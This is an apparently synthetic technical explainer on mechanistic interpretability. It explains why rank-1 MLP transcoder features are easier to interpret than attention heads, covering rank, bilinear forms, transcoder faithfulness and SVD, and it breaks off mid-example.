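# Why rank-1 analysis works for MLP transcoders but not for attention heads

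## Background: MLP layers, attention heads and the rank of a matrix

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained neural network computes. They look for parts of the network that each do something a person can describe, and then for the connections between those parts. Large language models alternate between multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers and attention layers, and researchers have made much more progress on the MLP layers. They can train a substitute for an MLP layer, called a transcoder, and a person can label many of its units after reading a page of example texts. An attention layer consists of units called heads. Some heads affect a model's behaviour as much as any transcoder unit does, but researchers rarely find a description of a head that stays accurate on ordinary text.

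Rank-1 analysis works for MLP transcoders but not for attention heads partly because a transcoder unit reads from one direction and writes to one direction, whereas an attention head's rule for matching one token with another can involve 64 or 128 directions at once.

### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Every later layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. It is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. Its width, d_model, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Layers read the stream by matrix multiplication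 and write to it by addition, so meaning is carried by directions in the stream rather than by individual coordinates. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model computes.

An MLP layer works at one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream vector x by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function σ (ReLU, for example, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by another matrix to return to width d_model:

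$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of x with its row of W_in and adds a multiple of its column of W_out to the stream. Many current models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, use gated neurons, which multiply two such readings together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active gated neuron still behaves approximately as if it read a single direction, which is the sum of its two input directions when its activation is positive and their difference when it is negative.

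Attention layers do what MLP layers cannot, which is to carry information from one position to another. Each contains many heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. To produce an output at position i, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream at i, and a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream at every position j up to and including i. All three are short. Their length, d_head, is often 64 or 128, somewhere between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of d_head, is the score for that pair of positions. A function called the softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. Finally the head averages the values with those weights and maps the average back to full width:

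$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

In models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues observed heads that partly specialise in words the tokenizer splits only when no space precedes them. For example, a tokenizer may store "Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split it into "R" and "alph" without the space. At the token "R", such a head attends to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and raises the probability that "alph" comes next. W_Q and W_K determine where the head attends, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there. Researchers therefore treat a head as two objects, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes as the QK circuit (where to attend) and the OV circuit (what the head reads and writes).

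Real models also normalise the residual stream vector before passing it to each layer. Apart from an overall scale factor that varies from vector to vector, this step can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, so it has little effect on the analysis.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers hope to find features in these vectors. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, or sometimes a small subspace, that represents one interpretable property, such as the text being in French. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender corresponds to a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, acknowledge that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily and use a provisional definition. One direction may not always be enough to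 represent a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, describes higher-dimensional features as quite plausible and the underlying theory as still little tested.

In language models, neurons that correspond to a single feature seem to be the exception. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. How serious this problem is depends on how strongly the neuron is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored units in Gemma 3 4B on how distinguishable their activating examples are. Single neurons did about as well as transcoder features when only each unit's strongest activations were used, but noticeably worse when examples were sampled from the whole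 range of activations.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

A positive h means that the first feature is present and a negative h means that the second is, so ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover the two features. The scheme fails only when both features occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. The scheme depends on the nonlinearity, because no linear readout of h explains more than half of the variance of either feature. It also depends on the features being rare, because common features would often occur together.

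Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie along perpendicular neuron axes and are both rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of those axes, each neuron responds to both features and is therefore polysemantic. But the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation separates them perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlap between feature directions, with the requirement that a decoder can still recover the features, rather than by how neurons respond.

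A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Bricken and colleagues used one to turn a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which they found easier to interpret than the neurons.

A transcoder is built in nearly the same way, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates the layer's computation and doesn't just reconstruct a vector. The Qwen-3 transcoders used in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) have 163,840 features each. For *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers labelled transcoder features by hand, using visual displays of each feature.

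### What the rank of a matrix measures

Rank makes precise the idea of reading one direction and writing one direction. Take two vectors u and v. Their outer product, written uvᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of u times the j-th entry of v. Multiplying an input x by this matrix gives

$$(uv^{\mathsf T})\,x = (v \cdot x)\,u$$

In words, the matrix takes one reading of x, its dot product with v, and returns that multiple of u. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Here are two matrices that differ in a single entry:

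$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

M has rank 1. Given an input (x₁, x₂), it multiplies the vector (1, 2) by the number 2x₁ + x₂, so every output lies on one line. Inputs that give the same number give the same output, so M maps both (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (2, 4). It maps (1, −2) to zero. This severely limits what M can do, but it also makes M easy to explain, because we only need to know what the direction (2, 1) represents in the input and what (1, 2) represents in the output.

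N has rank 2. It sends (1, 0) to (2, 4) as before, but it sends (0, 2) to (2, 6) and (1, −2) to (0, −2), and no two inputs share an output. Nothing disappears. There is more to explain, however, and not merely twice as much, because N also splits up in other ways:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

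There are infinitely many such splits, so choosing which pairs of directions to examine in N requires some further criterion. M has only one pair of directions, apart from how the scale is divided between them. A rank-64 matrix allows far more freedom in the choice than N does.

### Bilinear forms and the attention score

In an attention score the matrix has a different job. It does not turn one vector into another; it takes two vectors, one from each position, and returns one number. A function of this kind is a bilinear form if it is linear in each of its two inputs separately, so that doubling either vector doubles the result, and adding two vectors in either place adds the results. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, recasts attention in these terms. Once coordinates are fixed, every bilinear form comes from a matrix placed between the two vectors, and it has the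 rank of that matrix. For a head the matrix is W_Q transposed times W_K:

$$\text{score}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^{\mathsf T}\, W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The two small matrices show what rank means in this role. Let x be the vector on the query side and y the vector on the key side. Then

$$x^{\mathsf T} M y = (x_1 + 2x_2)(2y_1 + y_2)$$

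which is one reading of x multiplied by one reading of y. Whatever x is, it can rank the candidates y only by the quantity 2y₁ + y₂, from the top down or from the bottom up (or else it scores them all zero). N adds the term x₂y₂ to this product, and that is enough to let different queries apply different criteria. The query-side vector (1, 0) still scores y by 2y₁ + y₂, while (−2, 1) scores it by y₂ alone.

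The bilinear description covers only the attention score. The softmax is not bilinear, because the weight on one position depends on the scores of all the others. Many models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. As O'Desky points out, a head in such a model has a distinct bilinear form for each distance between the two tokens. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the bilinear property to break a score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, and they expect the basic approach to extend to rotary models.

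Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., May 2026), a paper about a tool for inspecting attention heads, notes that each transcoder neuron is a rank-1 object and therefore simple to reason about, while a head's score before the softmax is a bilinear form of rank d_head. The paper lists this as a separate obstacle from polysemanticity and superposition. Those two suggest that a single head is the wrong unit to study, and a better way of dividing up the layer would remove them. But the right unit may itself have high rank, and the field has little experience interpreting such units. A transcoder neuron reads from one direction and writes to one. With a d_head of 128, describing a head's scoring rule can take 128 pairs of directions, with no preferred way of choosing the pairs, and describing its OV circuit can take another 128.

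## Why a transcoder neuron is easy to interpret

The transcoder that stands in for an MLP layer has many more neurons than the layer itself, and training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, taking up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. Each neuron of a transcoder, which researchers usually call a feature, has an input direction e, an output direction d and a bias b. Given a residual stream vector x, its activation a and its output are

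$$a = \operatorname{ReLU}(e \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\,d$$

The transcoder adds these outputs and a constant vector to predict the MLP layer's output. Training penalises the squared error of that prediction and the size of the activations. The second penalty drives most activations to zero.

If e·x + b is negative, the neuron contributes nothing. If it is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and

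$$a\,d = (e \cdot x + b)\,d = (d e^{\mathsf T})\,x + b\,d$$

An active neuron therefore acts as the rank-1 matrix deᵀ, plus a shift bd that does not depend on x.

An ungated neuron in the original MLP layer follows the same formula, so having rank 1 does not guarantee that a neuron has one clear function. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one that promotes body parts after "own" and one that promotes time expressions after "upon". A transcoder neuron is easy to examine because it has rank 1, and sparse training makes it more likely to have a single function.

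### What the rank-1 form makes possible

Since the activation a is one number per token, a researcher can run the model over a large body of text, sort the tokens by a, and read the passages where it is highest. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder on the same layer's inputs. They shuffled the features together and rated them without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, 8 possibly interpretable and 1 not, compared with 38, 8 and 4 for the autoencoder.

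The top passages suggest what the neuron responds to, and we can check this against the weights without running any text. The dot product of e with a token's embedding measures how much that token would directly raise the activation. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish. Similarly, the dot products of d with the vectors the model uses to score next tokens show which tokens the neuron promotes.

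Features are easiest to label near the start and end of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes many early features that respond to particular tokens and many late ones that promote particular tokens, whereas features in the middle are more abstract. Even simple features can be mislabelled. For arithmetic, the researchers plotted features' activations on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that several of their labels were wrong. For instance, from text examples alone, they had labelled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, but it detects the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

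The connection between two neurons is just as compact. Suppose a neuron in a later transcoder has input direction e′. The earlier neuron has added a·d to the residual stream, so its contribution to the later neuron's input is

$$a\,(d \cdot e')$$

The activation a varies with the input, but d·e′ is fixed once the transcoders are trained. Sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed connection, because the layer's nonlinear neurons sit between them and make the effect of one feature on another depend on whatever else is active. A researcher can test the formula by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by s, which should change the later neuron's input by (s − 1)a(d·e′).

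Here is an example in a residual stream of width 3, ignoring normalisation and anything else that writes to the stream. Neuron A comes first and neuron B sits in a later layer:

$$e_A = (1,1,0),\; b_A = -1,\; d_A = (0,1,2); \qquad e_B = (0,1,1),\; b_B = -2$$

Their connection is d_A·e_B = 1 + 2 = 3. On the input x = (2, 1, 0), A has activation 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and adds (0, 2, 4) to the stream, which becomes (2, 3, 4). B then has activation 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. Adding up the separate contributions also gives 5, as in the first row of this table.

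| Input and intervention | Activation of A | Contribution of A to B | Contribution of x to B | Bias of B | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 | −2 | 5 |
| x = (4, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| x = (2, 1, 0), A doubled | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 | −2 | 11 |
| x = (2, 1, 0), A set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In the last row the contributions add up to −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so B is active on this input only because of A.

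Real models add two complications. The first is what lies between the two neurons. Normalisation rescales the stream, and attention heads carry part of A's output to other positions, where the contribution also depends on the attention weight and the head's OV circuit. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they take on the prompt under study. Every feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions, which they draw as a graph. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. On a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is why the head attended to "Sally".

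The other complication is interference. With millions of features in one residual stream, almost every pair has a nonzero dot product, including pairs that are never active together. Because of this, many of the strongest connections to a feature that promotes names of games made no sense. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together removed much of this interference, but it also made some very weak connections look important.

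Scaling features has mostly had the effects that the graphs predict. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but changing the ones digit to what 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92. The researchers usually changed several related features at once and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest, so these tests are fairly coarse.

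### Cross-layer transcoders

Similar features often appear in several successive layers, each strengthening the next. A separate transcoder for every layer turns this into a long chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They shortened such paths with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a neuron has one input direction but a separate output direction for the MLP layer at its own depth and for each later one. The prediction for the output of MLP layer ℓ is then

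$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell}\; \sum_i a_i^{\ell'}\, d_i^{\,\ell' \to \ell}$$

A neuron still has a single activation, and it still writes one direction into any given layer's output. Its connection to a later neuron is the dot product of e′ with the sum of the output directions for the layers in between.

The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. In an 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text. To study a single prompt, they add the error back as a separate term. The outputs then match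 exactly, but the transcoder may still have computed its part of the output differently from the model.

### Two premises and how well they hold

Luger and colleagues give two reasons why MLP layers are simpler to study than attention. First, a transcoder has the same architecture as the layer it replaces, so its features may be mechanistically faithful, meaning that they produce the output by the same steps as the layer. Second, each transcoder neuron is a rank-1 feature. They add in a footnote that faithfulness is an assumption and sometimes fails. The architectures also do not quite match in models with gated neurons, because a gated neuron has two input weight vectors and a standard transcoder neuron has one.

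Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small case where faithfulness fails although the architecture is right. The layer to imitate computes the absolute value of each coordinate, which takes two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_i) + \operatorname{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra neuron whose input and output directions lie along p, and it tilted the neurons for the first three coordinates so that they stay off at p. The output at p is still correct, and the sparsity penalty is smaller because one neuron is active instead of three, but the original layer processes p in the same way as any other input.

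The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a transcoder it is a sum of rank-1 matrices, one for each active neuron:

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The Jacobian of the absolute value is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input. The extra neuron adds a multiple of ppᵀ to the transcoder's Jacobian, so near p a small increase in the first input also raises the second and third outputs. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training almost completely removed the memorised point. Olah presents the note as preliminary. He doubts that the Jacobians should match exactly in real models, where superposition probably adds many small terms that are not worth modelling.

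Cross-layer transcoders carry a further risk, since a neuron that writes directly to later layers can skip a step that the model actually performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaces a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produces the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already pointed to a possible real case in the Copenhagen example, where the per-layer version shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer and the cross-layer version does not. They also compared the effects of small perturbations in the original model and in its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably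 over further layers.

These checks are all indirect, because nobody knows the true features of a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained a five-layer model on children's stories with only 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each MLP layer, which made its neurons interpretable enough to treat as the true features. For each neuron's output direction, they found the closest direction learned by a transcoder of the same size. The cosine similarity averaged 0.709, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. Predicting a layer's output from its input therefore seems to recover real units better than reconstructing the output alone. But the match is far from exact, even though a layer of sparse, interpretable neurons is about the easiest kind for a transcoder to match.

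The premise that each neuron is a feature has weaknesses. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, although many features promote the word. Each covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders gave narrower features. The researchers can still label these features, but they have to group them by hand to recover the concept they care about.

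### Transcoder features that copy neurons

The most direct evidence on both premises comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the layers they replace. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the share of features that were neuron features ranged from 5.9% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Neuron features are active far more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. They are much rarer in early layers.

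Faithfulness depended mostly on these copies. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and almost half of those were neuron features. In narrower transcoders, most of the reproducible features were neuron features. In one of the two training set-ups, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

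The other features can still be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never was. They also found transcoder features for "red" that are cleaner than the two to four polysemantic neurons they combine. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations. The 13 transcoders all belong to dense models, which run every MLP neuron on every token, and the study has only preliminary results for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each token. It also measures faithfulness only for very small changes to the input.

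Researchers may not need to train transcoders if the MLP's own neurons already contain much of what transcoders get right. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, recommend exhausting the neuron basis first and including neurons as a baseline for every new method. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders on their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced that result, but then trained one linear map to correct the output of the strongest neurons, and the corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This disagreement hardly affects the comparison with attention, because a strongly active MLP neuron is also approximately a rank-1 unit. Researchers can rank its examples, label its directions and test it by scaling, just as they can with a transcoder neuron.

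### MLP units of higher rank

Rank-1 units also have a cost, and addition shows it well. Before the ReLU, a neuron's response to two digits is the bias plus one term for each digit. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

where f is e·x + b for the given pair of digits. If the neuron is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive as well. No single neuron can detect that two digits add up to 5. The cross-layer transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku instead has many intermediate neurons that work like entries in a lookup table, such as the one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

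Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, regard this as inefficient, since other work suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. Their alternative, MOLT, replaces the fixed output direction with a matrix:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Here φ is an activation function that is zero for most units on most tokens, and the matrix UₜVₜ has a rank between 32 and 512. On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also closer to the original layer's. This may be because the Jacobian of a transcoder with 88 active neurons is a sum of 88 rank-1 matrices, so its rank is at most 88, whereas a single active transform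 can add hundreds to the rank of a MOLT's Jacobian.

A MOLT unit still has one activation per token, and Lindsey and colleagues found that its activation conditions are about as readable as a transcoder feature's. One unit is active on full stops, another on Spanish text. A unit's effect is harder to describe, because the direction it writes changes with x and there is no single d to label. The researchers first listed the pairs of input and output features that a transform connects most strongly, but could make little sense of the lists. Following transforms through individual prompts worked better, though some transforms still seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carries a France feature to a Paris feature. The work is preliminary, but it suggests that high rank makes a unit harder to describe even in an MLP layer, which involves no softmax or pairs of tokens. The survey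 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies MOLT as a change to the computational primitives, separate from transcoders.

Bilinear MLPs show how rank can appear when a researcher combines simple neurons. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study layers whose neurons multiply two readings of the input with no other nonlinearity. Such layers perform nearly as well as the gated ones in current models. Neuron k computes

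$$(w_k \cdot x)(v_k \cdot x) = x^{\mathsf T}(w_k v_k^{\mathsf T})\,x$$

which is a bilinear form of rank 1 with x in both places. An interesting output direction usually draws on many neurons, though. If neuron k contributes to it with weight uₖ, the form behind that direction is Q = Σₖ uₖwₖvₖᵀ, and its rank can be as high as the number of neurons or the width of the input, whichever is smaller.

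Since x appears on both sides, only the symmetric part of Q matters, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

$$x^{\mathsf T} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

This gives a natural order in which to examine the parts. In three small language models, Pearce and colleagues compared the activation of sparse autoencoder features on the layer's output with the prediction from the largest terms alone. On inputs where the feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. One feature needs both a negation such as "not" and a tendency towards negative words before it promotes words like "good". Its form has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). That is what a product of two readings looks like in this basis, because

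$$r s = \tfrac14 (r+s)^2 - \tfrac14 (r-s)^2$$

If only one of r and s is present, the two squares cancel. So two eigenvectors of opposite sign may together represent just one bilinear neuron.

A rank above 1 is therefore manageable when a few terms dominate. Pearce and colleagues expect difficulty when many terms are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular even if the meaningful directions are not. They must also start with a list of meaningful output directions, which in deep models comes from a sparse autoencoder. The symmetric form is possible only because both readings are of the same vector, whereas an attention score compares vectors from two different positions.

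## Where an attention head's rank comes from

A head computes each score from two short vectors, the query and the key, and their length limits the rank. Let f_r be row r of W_Q and g_r row r of W_K. Coordinate r of the query is f_r·x_i, and coordinate r of the key is g_r·x_j. The dot product of query and key multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

$$x_i^{\mathsf T} W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} (f_r \cdot x_i)(g_r \cdot x_j) = x_i^{\mathsf T}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} f_r\, g_r^{\mathsf T}\Big)\, x_j$$

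Each of the d_head terms in the attention score is a linear function of x_i times a linear function of x_j, so it is a bilinear form of rank 1. The QK matrix is therefore a sum of d_head outer products, and its rank is at most d_head. Dividing the score by the square root of d_head changes only the scale. The rank is lower than d_head only if the rows of W_Q, or those of W_K, are linearly dependent. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this happens only for a negligible set of weights.

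The same argument covers the OV circuit. If c_r is row r of W_V and o_r is column r of W_O, then

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} o_r\, c_r^{\mathsf T}$$

and again the rank is at most d_head. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) uses this bound in a proof about what attention layers can express. From that point of view a head's rank is low, because a matrix of width d_model could have rank d_model. It is high only in comparison with a transcoder neuron.

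*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the dimensions of two models that researchers often study. Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer with a d_head of 64, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 with a d_head of 128. At Llama's width of 4,096, a transcoder neuron has two vectors, or 8,192 numbers, plus a bias. A head uses four matrices of 128 by 4,096, or about 2.1 million numbers, which is as many as 256 transcoder neurons. We can't study the head as 256 separate rank-1 pieces, 128 in each circuit, because the pieces in the sums above are not well defined, and on the QK side the softmax makes the effect of each piece depend on the others. Without these problems, the head's size would only mean more work.

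### Why the coordinates of a query are not features

It is tempting to treat each of the 128 coordinates of a query as a feature, as one might treat each neuron of an MLP layer. However, we can change the coordinates without changing anything the head does. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the transpose of its inverse:

$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\mathsf T} k) = q^{\mathsf T}\Lambda^{\mathsf T}\Lambda^{-\mathsf T} k = q\cdot k$$

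Every score stays the same. Here is an example with a d_head of 2, one query and two keys:

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{-\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Query | Key A | Key B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 5) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Changed weights | (4, 5) | (4, −2) | (−5, 5) | 16 − 10 = 6 | −20 + 25 = 5 |

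With the original weights, a researcher might conclude that the first coordinate explains attention to A and the second explains attention to B. With the changed weights, the first coordinate counts heavily against B and the second counts against A. Both sets of weights give the same model, so neither account describes what the model computes. The angle between the keys also changes, from perpendicular in the first row to a cosine similarity of −0.95 in the second. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the lengths of queries and keys, and the angles between them, are properties of how the model is written down, not of the model itself.

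For a d_head of 128, Λ contains 16,384 numbers that can be chosen freely, since almost any choice is invertible. The OV circuit has the same freedom because W_O can undo a change of basis in W_V. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for models without rotary embeddings, which says that, exceptional weights aside, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ways to alter an attention layer's matrices without altering its output. The model's behaviour therefore determines only two products for each head, W_Q transposed times W_K and W_O times W_V. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) also identifies these products as the quantities that stay the same.

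This freedom exists because nothing nonlinear acts on the individual coordinates of queries, keys or values, as *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) notes. In an MLP layer, something does. Suppose two neurons have inputs of 3 and −2, which ReLU turns into 3 and 0. If we first mix the inputs with Λ, they become 1 and −1, and ReLU gives 1 and 0. Applying the inverse of Λ then gives 2 and −1 instead of 3 and 0. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, show that one can still reorder the neurons of an MLP layer, which doesn't mix them. One can also rescale a ReLU neuron without mixing it with others, by multiplying its input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output direction by the same number.

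Elhage and colleagues describe this difference as MLP activations having a privileged basis, while queries, keys and values do not. Researchers can therefore examine an MLP neuron by neuron, even though many neurons are polysemantic, but they have no comparable list of units to examine inside a head.

### What singular value decomposition can settle

One way around the problem is to ignore W_Q and W_K and decompose their product. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, do this with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as

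$$W_Q^{\mathsf T} W_K = \sum_{r=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_r\, u_r\, v_r^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The query-side directions u_r are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the key-side directions v_r. Each singular value σ_r measures how strongly its pair of directions contributes. The decomposition depends only on the product, so changing the basis of the queries and keys doesn't change it. If no two singular values are equal, the decomposition is also unique, apart from flipping the signs of u_r and v_r together. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest rank-k approximation to the matrix.

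SVD achieves this by requiring the directions to be perpendicular, and features need not be. Suppose a head matches each of two features with itself, equally strongly, and the features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

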